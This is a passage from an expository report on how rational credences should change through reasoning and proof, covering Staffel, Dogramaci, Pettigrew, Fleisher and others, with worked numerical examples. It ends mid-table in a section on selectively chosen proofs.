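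Staffel (2012), in *Can there be reasoning with degrees of belief?*, defines reasoning as forming or revising attitudes on the basis of other attitudes. In one of her examples, Franz believes that Hinz, Kunz or Waltraud will soon be his boss, that Hinz and Kunz would promote him, and that Waltraud would not. He arrives at a credence of 2/3 that he will be promoted. He has no new evidence to conditionalize on, and he may have had no earlier credence in a promotion to update. Staffel writes that much reasoning with credences "is done without taking into account new evidence", which makes conditionalization "irrelevant in these cases".

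Even people who get new evidence have to reason in this way. When Garber's first physicist learns that relativity entails the anomaly, she still has to divide 0.15 by 0.25 to find her new credence. If she could accept the result only by conditionalizing on it, she would have to do another division, and so on without end. So anyone who conditionalizes must change some credences by reasoning alone. This regress argument is this report's own, but Dogramaci makes a related claim, that people should follow conditionalization only because more basic rules of reasoning justify it. The argument leaves open whether a finished proof is also evidence.

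### Having support and using it

Epistemologists distinguish two ways a belief or credence can be justified. A person has propositional justification for it if she has adequate support for it, whether or not she holds it. She has doxastic justification if she holds it on the basis of that support. For example, someone may read a study that supports the claim that coffee is good for you, but believe the claim only out of wishful thinking. She has propositional but not doxastic justification for her belief.

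Dogramaci accuses Bayesians of confusing propositional with doxastic justification. They state probabilism as a condition on having rational credences, which makes it a claim about doxastic justification and implies that anyone unsure of an unproved theorem has irrational credences. Dogramaci is open to the weaker claim that everyone has propositional justification for coherent credences. This would be true if a person who followed the right rules of reasoning relentlessly and without error would end up with coherent credences.

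Lagrange's theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares (7 is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1) follows from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic. Someone who accepts the axioms may have support for the theorem, but she cannot rationally infer it from them in one leap. She, or somebody she trusts, has to derive it in small steps, each of which follows a rule such as modus ponens. Dogramaci holds that the same is true of credences: a credence is rational if and only if, and because, the reasoning that led to it followed the correct rules. On this view, a proof gives a mathematician a way to use support she may already have.

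In her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Staffel applied the distinction between propositional and doxastic rationality to logical omniscience. As Jackson describes it in *Settling the Unsettled*, two students consider a tautology that neither has worked out. One has credence 1 in it and the other has credence 0.5. The first student's credence is propositionally but not doxastically rational, while the second student's is doxastically but not propositionally rational.

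Jackson points out two drawbacks of this solution. Philosophers usually assume that doxastic rationality implies propositional rationality, but the second student has the first without the second. The solution also requires each person's evidence to fully support every tautology, even those she could not work out with unlimited time, and Jackson doubts that anyone's evidence does.

The second drawback is less of a problem for Dogramaci, who leaves open which claims we have propositional justification for. Declan Smithies has argued that we have it for all logical truths, and that an ideally rational person would therefore believe them all. Dogramaci rejects that inference, because having enough support for a claim permits a person to believe it but doesn't oblige her to.

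### Norms for states and norms for reasoning

Dogramaci's norms come in two sets. The first set is static, meaning it constrains a person's credences at a single time. Dogramaci adapts H1 and H3 from Hacking's proposals and adds the other two.

| Norm | What the person can know | What her credences must then be |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | p is true | 1 in p |
| H3 | p and q are not both true | the credence in "p or q" is the sum of those in p and q |
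| H-Entailment | it is not the case that p is true and q false | at least as high in q as in p |
| H-Partition | exactly one claim in a set is true | the credences in the set sum to 1 |

Hacking's versions of the norms applied only to what a person knows. Dogramaci replaces "knows" with "can know", since otherwise a person could escape a norm just by refusing to believe something. Dogramaci doesn't analyze "can know", but assumes that people can know whatever follows by a simple deductive step and can't know a remote consequence, such as Fermat's last theorem, without a proof.

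None of the norms refers to logic or necessity. If a detective knows that either the butler or the maid, but not both, committed a murder, her credences that the butler did it and that the maid did it must sum to 1, even though her knowledge is entirely empirical. The norms therefore don't require Garber's entailment sentence.

Each norm applies only to claims that the person has considered or ought to consider. This restriction comes from Harman's advice against cluttering the mind, and anyone who adopts it has to answer an argument by David Christensen. Christensen imagines Kelly, who is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger and that she is near one, but is not confident that she is in danger. She is plainly irrational. If every failure to take a simple step is irrational, then a fully rational person would be logically omniscient, because a chain of simple steps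 leads to every consequence in elementary logic.

Dogramaci replies that Kelly's mistake is serious because she ought to be interested in whether she is in danger. She may ignore most of what follows from her beliefs because she has no comparable interest in it. Christensen also compares ideal rationality with ideal chess, which even Garry Kasparov cannot play. But a chess player must move on every turn, while a thinker can often decline to form an opinion.

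The reply is convincing for clutter, but less clearly so when someone cares a great deal about a theorem she cannot yet prove. If she ought to be interested in every lemma on the way to it, the norms require her to take each step, and so to find the proof. Dogramaci could answer that she doesn't know which of the countless available steps lead to the theorem, and so has no reason to be interested in those rather than others. That seems right, but it makes the norms depend on a judgment about what deserves attention, and Dogramaci leaves that judgment to intuition.

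The second set of norms is dynamic. These concern how a person revises her credences, and on what basis:

- HD-1: if she is considering p and evidence through which she can know p, she must adopt credence 1 in p on the basis of that evidence.
- HD-3: if she can know that p and q are not both true, she must use that knowledge to make her credence in "p or q" equal the sum of the other two.
- HD-Entailment: if she can know that it is not the case that p is true and q false, and her credence in q is lower than in p, she must use that knowledge to raise the first or lower the second until q is at least as credible as p.
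- HD-Partition: if she can know that exactly one of several claims is true, she must use that knowledge to make her credences in them sum to 1.

HD-1 lets a proof count as evidence in a broad sense. It differs from Garber's account in that the person responds by following a rule for that step instead of conditionalizing.

Dogramaci thinks the dynamic norms explain the static ones. A person might come to satisfy H-Entailment through a bizarre train of thought, and her credences would then fit together without being rational. The dynamic norms require her to reach those credences by suitable reasoning. The dynamic norms also overlap a good deal, which would be inelegant in a list of mathematical axioms, but Dogramaci sees no reason why the basic norms of reasoning should be few or independent.

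### Permissions to take a single step

In *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, Dogramaci proposes narrower rules, each of which gives a permission that strong contrary reasons can defeat.

- R1: if you know p, or grasp a proof of it, you may adopt credence 1 in p.
- R2-a: if you know that p and q exclude each other, and have rational credences x in p and y in q, you may adopt x + y in "p or q".
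- R2-b: if you know that they exclude each other, and have a rational credence z in "p or q", you may revise your credences in p and q so that they sum to z.
- R3: if you have a rational credence x in p and a rational credence y in q given p, you may adopt xy in "p and q".

R3 changes how conditional credence is understood. On the usual definition, the credence in q given p is a ratio of two other credences, so a person needs an opinion about "p and q" before she can have it. Dogramaci treats conditional credence as a separate attitude that people can reason from. A person who knows that half the cars on a road are red and a sixth of the red ones are BMWs can work out that the next car has a 1/12 chance of being a red BMW, without already having an opinion about red BMWs. Dogramaci cites experiments by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues in which even young children reason well about such problems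 when they can think in terms of frequencies.

A person's interests can turn these permissions into requirements. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read a description of Linda, a former student activist, and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Dogramaci would excuse someone who formed the two credences separately, because a generally useful heuristic produced them. But the experimenters asked people to rank the two claims, which requires reasoning about them together, and a person who does that would be irrational not to change her mind.

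The two sets of rules give different results for Mercury's orbit, an example Dogramaci doesn't discuss. HD-Entailment doesn't require Einstein to change his credences, because he was certain of the anomaly and so already at least as confident of it as of relativity. R1 and R3 can raise a physicist's credence in relativity. Garber's first physicist had credence 0.6 in relativity given the entailment. The derivation lets her adopt credence 1 in the entailment, and R3 then gives her 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 in the conjunction of the two. Since she now has credence 0 in relativity without the entailment, her credence in relativity must also be 0.6, which is Garber's answer. But Dogramaci says that several rules lie behind R3, and one of them would presumably let her keep her old credence of 0.3 in relativity and lower her conditional credence to match. The account gives no reason to prefer raising her credence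 in relativity to lowering her conditional credence.

Staffel and Dogramaci disagree about what such reasoning concerns. Dogramaci holds that someone has a credence of 0.7 in rain exactly when she believes that the chance of rain, relative to her evidence, is 0.7. Staffel denies this, because a person can be fairly confident of something while unsure of its probability.

The example of a remote digit of π supports Staffel's view. If calculating the digit adds no evidence, then the chance that it is a 2, relative to the evidence, is the same before and after the calculation, so it must have been 0 or 1 before the calculation too. Someone who realizes this can still have a credence of 1/10, but she can hardly believe that the chance is 1/10. Dogramaci could say that the chance changes, but that would mean the calculation added to her evidence.

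### Where to move from 0.7 and 0.5

Suppose someone has read about two conjectures without comparing them. The first, p, is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The second, q, is that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. She has credence 0.7 in p and 0.5 in q (invented figures). Then she sees a proof that p implies q. Subtracting 3 from any odd number greater than 5 leaves an even number greater than 2. If p is true, that even number is the sum of two primes, so the original number is the sum of those two primes and 3, which is also prime.

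She can no longer keep both credences. Under HD-Entailment, she can raise her credence in q to 0.7, lower her credence in p to 0.5, or move both to 0.6. HD-Entailment also permits 0.7 in p and 0.95 in q, or 0.1 in p and 0.5 in q.

Dogramaci compares this choice to the one between modus ponens and modus tollens. Someone who believes p and learns that p implies q can come to believe q, or can give up p because q seems incredible. The right response depends on how strong her reasons are for p and against q, and Dogramaci admits to having no general account of strength.

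Logic does allow her this freedom, but the right change depends on what her credences are based on. Suppose her 0.7 in p came from reading that computers have checked an enormous number of cases, and her 0.5 in q was based on almost no evidence. Then she should move to about 0.7 in both. If instead an expert had given her grounds for doubting q, and her 0.7 in p was a guess, she should lower p. Her credences and the proof are the same in both situations, so no rule based only on them could give the right answer in both.

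This freedom is a defect, though, if one wants a complete rule for logical learning. Nothing in the proof supports jumping to a credence of 0.95 in q, but HD-Entailment by itself does not rule it out. Only Dogramaci's general requirement that good reasoning must lead to the credence could rule it out, and the rules that would make this requirement precise are still missing.

Pettigrew's rule is stricter here. In its simplest application, with worlds that settle only p and q, the proof rules out the world where p is true and q is false. Given her credences, that world's weight can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. If it is 0.2, she moves to 0.625 in both claims. If she treated p and q as independent, the weight is 0.35, and she moves to about 0.54 in p and 0.77 in q. If it is 0.5, she moves to 0.4 in p and 1 in q. Her credence in p falls and her credence in q rises in every case, so she can't reach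 any of the three natural responses. Garber's model allows all three if she also had a suitable credence in the sentence "p implies q".

A defender of Pettigrew's rule can add that someone who planned to move to 0.7 in both conjectures would be open to a Dutch book across those four worlds. But this person had never compared the conjectures, so she had no plan for a bookmaker to exploit. The third view has its clearest advantage here, since it applies to people whose proofs surprise them.

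### Repairing credences that do not fit together

Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* suggests a way to narrow the choice. According to Jackson, the book uses several distance measures to assess how far a person's credences are from coherence, and argues that some ways of becoming coherent always make the credences more accurate. The table applies this idea to the two conjectures, using squared error. The calculation is this report's own.

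| Credences in p and q | Error if both are true | Error if only q is true | Error if both are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 (before the proof) | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Of the three responses, only setting both credences to 0.6 reduces her error whatever the truth is. It is also the coherent pair closest to her old credences on the ordinary measure of distance. This makes it a sensible choice if she cannot tell which of her two opinions is better supported. If she can tell, she has reason to expect a larger gain from a different response, and a guaranteed improvement of 0.02 matters little.

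Staffel calls the theory evaluative, meaning that it assesses how rational a thinker is from outside, and she does not offer it as a guide for such decisions. She considers advice on improvement largely a matter for psychology and teaching. Jackson finds this disappointing in a book about non-ideal thinkers, and compares ethics, where philosophers study what people ought to do without also studying how to teach it to children. The comparison seems fair, because the person with the two conjectures wants to know which credences to adopt, not how to learn number theory or improve her temperament.

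Chapter 7 of the book distinguishes three kinds of change in people who start from irrational credences. In the first, a person revises the attitudes she already has without learning anything. In the second, she adds a new attitude, again without learning anything, as Franz does when he first considers his promotion. In the third, she responds to new evidence. The case of the two conjectures is of the first kind if the short proof was available to her all along.

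The third kind needs separate treatment because the formula for conditionalization can fail when credences are incoherent. For example, someone with credence 0.5 in E and 0.6 in "X and E" would get a new credence of 1.2 in X on learning E. Staffel and De Bona later extended the Dutch book argument for conditionalization to such people in *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2022). They also wrote the defence of superconditionalization for agents who learn logical facts. So Staffel's work on reasoning is not a rejection of the rival accounts, and one could accept a conditionalizing rule for some logical learning and separate standards for the thinking that leads up to it.

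### Credences held partway through

A mathematician halfway through a proof has credences, and it is not obvious what could make them rational. Staffel, in *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, calls them transitional attitudes and contrasts them with the terminal attitudes people reach when they finish deliberating. Her example is Una, a logic student who has to decide whether a formula is a tautology. Una starts with a credence of 0.5. Writing out the truth table raises it to 0.8, and a second proof by a different method makes her virtually certain. In another version, she runs out of time after the truth table and writes "tautology" while still at 0.8.

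Una's credence of 0.8 is transitional because she means to check her work. For a less careful student who always stops at the truth table, the same credence would be final. Whether an attitude is transitional depends on its place in the procedure the thinker is carrying out, and Staffel accepts that the boundary between transitional and final attitudes may be vague.

Neither propositional nor doxastic justification suits these attitudes. In Staffel's other example, Detective Fletcher looks over the evidence in a murder case and becomes 90% confident that Fred is guilty. She then notices inconsistencies, realizes that someone has framed him, and lowers her confidence to 2%. Her evidence never changed and supported Fred's innocence from the start, so she never had propositional justification for the 90%, and on the usual view she cannot have had doxastic justification without it. But it would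 have been irrational for her to think Fred innocent before she noticed the inconsistencies. Counting only the evidence she had considered doesn't help, because in a sense she had already considered all of it.

Her verdict on the two students in *Unsettled Thoughts* allowed a credence to be doxastically rational without propositional support. The article instead keeps the usual connection between the two and concludes that unfinished reasoning needs a separate standard. In *Unfinished business*, Staffel (2025) develops this standard, which she calls pro tem rationality, and contrasts it with pro toto rationality, the standard for finished conclusions. In *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* (2023), she argues that someone who gets evidence that their reasoning may have gone wrong can no longer hold their conclusion as a terminal attitude, but may still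 be justified in holding it as a transitional one.

Staffel observes that people are reluctant to act on transitional credences or to assert them, and that they seldom use them to update other opinions. Waiting in this way would help the student with the truth table for Peirce's law, whose confidence that her train was late drifted as she ruled out worlds row by row. If she updates her other opinions only when the table is complete, the drift never occurs. However, mathematicians often have to act before they finish, for instance when they decide whether a conjecture deserves another year of work. They need to know which partial results may influence their other opinions, and Staffel leaves that question for further investigation.

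One objection is that reasoning produces new evidence, which would make transitional attitudes unnecessary. On this view, Una's completed truth table is new evidence, and her credence of 0.8 is what her evidence then supports. Staffel replies that this view erases the difference between having evidence and recognizing what it supports. If it were right, Fletcher could not truthfully say that she had misread the evidence at first. Her evidence would also have supported no answer before she began to think, although we normally suppose that evidence can support a conclusion that nobody has yet drawn.

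This is a good reply to someone who thinks that all reasoning creates evidence. Staffel grants that her view is compatible with a more moderate one, on which reasoning sometimes creates evidence. A defender of conditionalization can adopt the moderate view and say that completing a proof creates evidence. For example, someone who calculates a digit of π also learns that her calculation came out as a 2, which is an ordinary fact about what happened on her paper. The claim that logical learning involves no new evidence is therefore more secure when someone notices a connection between two familiar ideas than when she does a long computation.

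### Joining what the mind keeps apart

In the related fragmentation models that Schwarz criticized, deduction combines information that a person already has but keeps separate. David Lewis gave himself as an example. He once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different beliefs on different occasions, so he never noticed that the three were inconsistent.

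Fleisher, in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, adds the case of Julie, who knows that her room is a square with sides of 9 feet, how to find the area of a square, and that 9 × 9 is 81. In the shop, she still doesn't know how much carpet to buy. Difficulty with recall alone can keep people from using what they know. For example, many people cannot name a country with three u's in its name, but agree at once that Uruguay is one.

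To model this, Fleisher follows Rayo in giving a person a separate credence function for each task, together with the background knowledge available for that task. Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) builds a decision theory on the same idea, using a family of credence functions, each tied to a kind of choice. When Julie does the multiplication, she transfers knowledge from one fragment to another. One could describe her as conditionalizing, since the fact she already knew is new to the fragment she uses in the shop.

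Fleisher applies the model to Mercury's anomaly. When Einstein evaluated relativity, he could open a fragment for that purpose and leave the anomaly out of its background knowledge. Within that fragment his credence in the anomaly is below 1, and conditionalizing on it raises his credence in relativity. In other fragments, such as the one he used for teaching astrophysics, he remained certain of the anomaly. Fleisher argues that Garber's hand-held calculator was already a kind of fragment.

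Fleisher requires a person's fragments to start from the same or similar prior credences, and proposes limits on what else may be left out along with the evidence. Without these restrictions, a theorist could excuse almost any behavior by adding a fragment, a problem similar to Dogramaci's worry about personally possible worlds.

The model explains well how old evidence can still count in favor of a theory, but not what Einstein gained from his derivation. Fleisher builds each fragment from logically possible worlds. If relativity and the background knowledge entail the anomaly, Einstein's credence in the anomaly given relativity must be 1 within his fragment, whether or not he has done the calculation. On this model, he could therefore have evaluated the theory correctly before deriving anything.

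Fragmentation also doesn't settle how the person with the two conjectures should change her credences once she considers the conjectures together. It plausibly explains why she had credence 0.7 in one and 0.5 in the other, namely that she kept them in different fragments.

### Questions and algorithms

Other philosophers treat belief as relative to a question. *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, by Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, gives the example of Chip, who believes that the security code on his debit card is 107 but does not believe that the code is prime, although 107 is necessarily prime. On the question-sensitive view, Chip has a belief in answer to "What is the code?" but none in answer to "Is the code prime?"

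Kipper and colleagues argue that this does not go far enough. "The code is prime" is also a partial answer to "What is the code?", and it follows from "The code is 107". The view therefore implies that, relative to that question, Chip believes his code is prime after all.

They also doubt some defenders' assumption that a question's difficulty depends on how finely one must divide up the possibilities to answer it. Describing a chess position takes about 133 bits, while saying whether it contains a forced checkmate takes one. Yet a player can take in the position at a glance and may be unable to find the mate in a lifetime. She may even know a procedure that would settle the question but take far too long to carry out.

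On their own account, therefore, to believe something is to be disposed, in the circumstances normal for that belief, to use an algorithm that makes one act on the information soon enough to be useful. Chip has a quick way of producing the digits of his code but no quick way of telling whether they form a prime. The account also explains why beliefs tend to come in groups. Most people check whether 294 is divisible by 6 partly by checking whether it is divisible by 2, so anyone who believes it is divisible by 6 will usually believe it is divisible by 2. Someone who had merely memorized the multiples of 6 might not.

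This gives a natural answer to Schwarz's question about the chess player. Her friend's explanation gave her a short procedure for finding the mate, so she can now act on information she could not use in time before. However, Kipper and colleagues model belief as something a person either has or lacks. A new procedure can explain why the person with the two conjectures now treats them as connected, but it does not provide a credence for either.

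## Proofs that are mistaken, reported or selected

Most of the reasoners in the examples so far have read or worked out a correct proof. A real mathematician may have made a mistake, may have only a colleague's word for a theorem, or may have seen only the proofs that somebody chose to show her. What she should think depends on exactly what she has learned, which might be that the theorem is true, that she has found what looks like a proof of it, or that someone claims to have a proof.

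### What a search can turn up

Suppose a mathematician has credence 0.6 in T, a conjecture about all whole numbers. She sets aside a week to look for a proof while her computer searches for a counterexample. She gives herself a 10% chance of finding a proof if T is true, and the computer a 70% chance of finding a counterexample if T is false.

| Outcome | Her credence that it will happen | Her credence in T afterward |
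|---|---|---|
| She finds a proof | 0.06 | 1 |
| The computer finds a counterexample | 0.28 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.66 | 0.82 |

She will most likely learn neither T nor not-T. That should raise her credence in T to 0.54/0.66, or about 0.82, because a counterexample would probably have turned up by then if T were false. If she had planned only for learning T and for learning not-T, she would have no plan for this outcome.

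Even when she finds a proof, she learns both T and that a week was enough to prove it, which may make her more hopeful about similar conjectures. Conditionalizing on T alone would leave out this second piece of information.

In *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, Pettigrew (2020) describes each possible lesson as the agent becoming certain of some claim E, and of nothing stronger, by a given time. This is a fact about the agent, so E can be true without her becoming certain of it, as when T is true and she finds no proof. She can also become certain of E when it is false.

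### When the certainty is misplaced

Mathematicians become certain of falsehoods more often than outsiders might expect. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, Lamport (2022) examined 84 reviews of published papers written by the algebraist George Bergman, who read the papers with unusual care. Bergman reported a serious error in 28 of these reviews and an incorrect result in 11. The papers came from one small field and were not a random sample, and Lamport had to judge which errors were serious. However, Lamport knew of no other data on the question.

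Michael Rescorla pointed out that the usual Dutch book argument for conditionalization does not cover such mistakes, because it assumes that whatever the agent becomes certain of is true. The agent in the earlier example has credence 0.8 in E and 0.4 in X & E, and plans to have credence 0.4 in X on learning E. She buys one ticket on X & E for 0.40 and another for 0.08 that returns 0.40 if E is false. When she becomes certain of E, she sells a ticket on X for 0.40.

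Staffel and De Bona work out what happens if E is false but she and the bookmaker both become certain that it is true. Her first ticket is worthless and her second returns 0.40, so she loses 0.08 on the two. But she has also sold a ticket on X, and the first ticket no longer covers it. If X is true, she must pay out 1 and loses 0.68 overall, but if X is false, she gains 0.32, so the bookmaker cannot guarantee her a loss.

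Pettigrew avoids this difficulty in his argument for superconditionalization (his rule for agents who rule out worlds) by counting only the worlds the agent still considers possible after the lesson. This fits his account of learning, on which she has discarded all the others. She is certain that she is in one of the remaining worlds, and she loses money in every one, so she should consider her plan bad.

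Staffel and De Bona call this restriction pseudo-factivity. Pettigrew calculates the agent's losses as if the lesson were true, without assuming that it is. Staffel and De Bona find the resulting argument too weak, even from the agent's own point of view. Sensible people know that they are sometimes certain of falsehoods, although they can't say which ones. An agent who knows this might wonder whether always following the rule is a good policy, and the argument doesn't show that it is, because it covers only the worlds where she is right.

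### The weak General Reflection Principle

A principle about present and future credences removes the restriction. Let c be the agent's present credences, and let c₁ to cₙ be all the sets of credences she might have at some later time. The weak General Reflection Principle, which Pettigrew adapted from van Fraassen, requires that there be weights λ₁ to λₙ, none below 0 and all summing to 1, such that for every claim X

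c(X) = λ₁c₁(X) + … + λₙcₙ(X).

In other words, her present credences must be a weighted average of the ones she might come to have. The mathematician with a week to spare satisfies this, since 0.06 × 1 + 0.28 × 0 + 0.66 × 0.82 is 0.6.

The same weights must apply to every claim. In Pettigrew's example, someone has credence 0.3 in X and 0.6 in Y, and will later have either credence 0 in both or credence 1 in both. Each present credence is a weighted average of 0 and 1, but the two averages require different weights, so she violates the principle.

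Conditionalization follows from the principle in three steps. Suppose that the propositions the agent might learn, E₁ to Eₙ, are mutually exclusive, and that she plans to be certain of whichever one she learns.

1. Only cⱼ gives Eⱼ any credence, and it gives Eⱼ credence 1. So c(Eⱼ) = λⱼ.
2. For the same reason, c(X & Eⱼ) = λⱼcⱼ(X).
3. Dividing the second equation by the first gives cⱼ(X) = c(X & Eⱼ)/c(Eⱼ), as long as c(Eⱼ) is above 0.

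None of these steps assumes that Eⱼ is true.

The Dutch book argument for the principle also works without that assumption, because the bookmaker offers the same later bet whatever the agent has become certain of. Suppose the agent with credence 0.8 in E is offered a package that pays her 1 if X and E are both true and costs her 0.40 if E is true. The package is now worth 0.40 − 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.08 to her. If she becomes certain of E, she will have credence 0.40 in X & E, so the package will be worth 0.40 − 0.40 = 0. If she becomes certain that E is false, it will also be worth 0. She will therefore pay 0.08 for it now and give it back for nothing later. She loses 0.08 whether or not E is true, and whether or not she was right about it.

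Pettigrew proved his results for agents with a credence in every logically possible world. Staffel and De Bona extend them to agents who consider some impossible worlds possible and who may have credences in only a few sentences. Such an agent often has no definite expected value for a bet, so they say she prefers one bet to another only if it does better on every set of weights that fits her credences. They prove that an agent violates the principle exactly when a bookmaker can guarantee her a loss in every personally possible world, including those she would have ruled out. She also violates it exactly when some other combination of present and future credences would be more accurate in each of those worlds, whichever lesson she received there.

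By itself, the principle does not require anyone to learn anything, since someone who plans to keep her present credences whatever happens satisfies it trivially. Staffel and De Bona therefore add that the credences she plans to adopt on learning Eᵢ must be ones that a person certain of Eᵢ could coherently have. They prove that any plan that satisfies both this condition and the principle obeys superconditionalization.

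The theorem covers agents who become certain of a logical falsehood. A mathematician who mistakenly becomes certain of a false lemma keeps only worlds in which the lemma is true, all of which are logically impossible. The theorem still applies to her because it doesn't require the actual world to be among those she keeps. The bets that Staffel and De Bona use in the proof cancel exactly, so she loses the same amount whichever world she is in.

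The principle also applies to changes in which an agent doesn't become certain of anything. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves that the principle holds exactly when one can represent the change as conditionalization on a proposition in some richer set of possibilities, even if the agent could not state that proposition. The construction pairs each world w with each possible later set of credences cᵢ and gives the pair the weight λᵢcᵢ(w). Conditionalizing on the pairs that contain cᵢ then yields cᵢ.

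Huttegger concludes that a change in credence that violates the principle is not a response to learning and is therefore irrational. Forgetting is a familiar cause of such changes. But satisfying the principle doesn't make a change good, since someone who miscalculates can still satisfy it.

### Bob's tree swing

Staffel and De Bona illustrate this with Bob, who is thinking of hanging a swing from a tree for his children. He tries to calculate whether the tree can withstand the force, which is well within his abilities, but he makes an error and wrongly concludes that the swing is safe. Superconditionalization requires him to update on this result and so become confident that he can go ahead. That seems too lenient, even for a theory about people with ordinary limitations. Staffel and De Bona consider five responses.

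One response is to accept the verdict. Suppose that swings are safe in trees of species A but not in trees of species B, and that an expert mistakenly tells Bob his tree belongs to species A. Most people would say that Bob reasons well if he builds the swing on this advice. On this response, the same is true of the miscalculation, because rationality depends entirely on the agent's own perspective, however mistaken.

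Another option is to keep the rule and add separate norms for its inputs. If you believe you are the pope, you should infer that you are Catholic, but the first belief may itself be irrational. Ordinary Bayesians already need such norms, since conditionalization allows people to become certain of a lucky guess. The new framework needs more of them because, unlike ordinary Bayesianism, it also allows certainty in mathematical falsehoods. Whether a subtle slip by Bob counts as irrational would depend on how strict the norms are. The drawback is that many questions one might have expected the formal theory to answer are then left to these extra norms.

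Staffel and De Bona reject the view that the framework describes how people reason rather than setting a norm. Their reason, given in reply to Dogramaci, is that norms nobody could break would yield no predictions.

Those who think the framework goes too far might reject the impossible worlds and say that Bayesian theory is only about propositional justification. On this view, Bob's evidence supported the correct answer all along, so his confidence in the swing is irrational. The difficulty with this view resembles the one Jackson raised. Even if a person's evidence in some sense settles Goldbach's conjecture, she may have no hope of working out how.

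Some philosophers hold that only knowledge counts as evidence, and that nobody should conditionalize on a falsehood. They usually excuse people who did everything they could to know something but failed, and say these people should reason as they would if they had succeeded. Staffel and De Bona point out that their theorem supports this advice. The position therefore becomes a version of the view that adds separate norms for inputs.

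Staffel and De Bona leave three responses open: accepting the verdict, supplementing the rule, and rejecting the impossible worlds. Rejecting the impossible worlds may be correct as an account of what Bayesian theory describes, but it doesn't help Bob decide how to respond to his own calculation. Supplementing the rule is more useful, provided someone can say when a calculation justifies certainty.

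Bob can often treat the result of his calculation as evidence. Suppose he starts with credence 0.5 that the swing is safe, and his calculations of this kind are right 95% of the time. When he learns that his calculation came out as "safe", his credence rises to 0.95. A 5% chance that a child will fall is a good reason to check again. If an equally reliable, independent method gives the same answer, his credence rises to about 0.997. If he repeats the first calculation with the same wrong formula, his credence should hardly rise.

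However, Bob can't treat every step of a calculation in this way, or he would face the same regress as someone who tried to conditionalize on every division. The theorem describes how people should respond to the certainties they form, including mistaken ones.

### Taking someone's word for a theorem

A report of a proof is ordinary empirical evidence, so an agent can use Bayes' theorem to update her odds on the theorem reported, as Howson did for relativity. Suppose a student has credence 0.5 in a theorem T and thinks her professor would announce a proof this year with probability 0.3 if T is true and 0.02 if it is false. The announcement multiplies her odds by 0.3/0.02 = 15 and raises her credence to about 0.94. A logically omniscient student would already know whether T is true, so she would learn only about the professor.

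*The role of testimony in mathematics* argues that a mathematician who plans to rely on a proof without checking it herself has much to gain from first requiring that several experts have checked it. Lamport's counts give a rough idea of how much. Bergman reported incorrect results in 11 of 84 cases, which puts the odds that a published result is correct at about 6.6 to 1, or a credence of 0.87. If an expert who checks the paper is three times as likely to approve a correct result as an incorrect one, two independent approvals would raise the odds to about 60 to 1, or a credence of 0.98.

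The checks may not be independent, though. Bergman found eight incorrect results in the first 51 papers, two of them because they relied on other papers in the group. If several experts trust the same faulty lemma, their approvals provide little more evidence than a single approval.

A reader also needs separate credences in the theorem and in the proof. According to *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, flawed proofs seem to have true conclusions much more often than false ones. Lamport's figures give weaker support for this, since 11 of the 28 papers with errors had an incorrect result. On these figures, a reader who learns that a paper contains a serious error should still have a credence of up to 17/28, or about 0.61, in its result. This is an upper limit because Bergman may not have noticed every incorrect result.

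Garber's model accommodates reports easily. The physicist adds to her calculator a sentence representing the report and conditionalizes on it, which changes her credence in X, the sentence "relativity entails the anomaly". In the earlier example, Garber's first physicist had credence 0.25 in X, and her credence in relativity was 0.6 given X and 0.2 given not-X. If the report raises her credence in X to 0.9 and has no other bearing on relativity, her credence in relativity becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, slightly less than the 0.6 she would reach by checking the derivation.

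On Pettigrew's account, a student who is told a theorem by a logic tutor she fully trusts rules out every world where the theorem is false. If she trusts the tutor only partly, she rules out the worlds where the tutor says nothing but keeps some where the tutor is wrong. This requires worlds that differ in what the tutor says as well as in whether the theorem is true.

Dogramaci's rule allows credence 1 to anyone who knows a theorem or grasps a proof of it, so someone who can come to know the theorem from a reliable report may become certain of it. A less reliable report is new evidence, and the account of reasoning without new evidence adds little to the usual calculation. That account does explain a difference between the student and the professor. The student's credence is based on the announcement, so she should lower it if the professor withdraws the claim without explaining why. Someone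 who has followed the proof has another basis for her credence and may reasonably look for the supposed error before giving up that credence.

### Choosing which proofs to show

People can mislead without saying anything false. In Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, someone hires a clever arguer to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can make only true statements but can leave facts out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds, and the buyer must decide how much weight to give this.

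The same thing can happen with proofs. Suppose that an agent conditionalizes on "if p then q" after seeing a proof of it. This rules out the case in which p is true and q is false, and leaves every case in which p is false. So

new odds on p = old odds on p × c(q | p).

If c(q | p) is 1/2, a proof that p implies q halves her odds on p. Suppose she starts with credence 1/2 in p and sees proofs that p implies one claim after another, each of which she considers 50% likely given p and the earlier claims. Her credence in p falls to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9. Proofs that not-p implies various claims, which she considers 50% likely given not-p, each double her odds on p, so three of them bring her back to 1/2.

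An agent can reasonably become less confident in a claim p on learning what it implies. The axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this absurd may reasonably doubt the axiom. But the person choosing the proofs can also pick implied claims that are themselves theorems, and then the implications are no reason to doubt p. The following table shows what happens when the agent at first considers p and q independent.

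| Case | At first | After a proof that p implies q | After a proof of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| p and not-q | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
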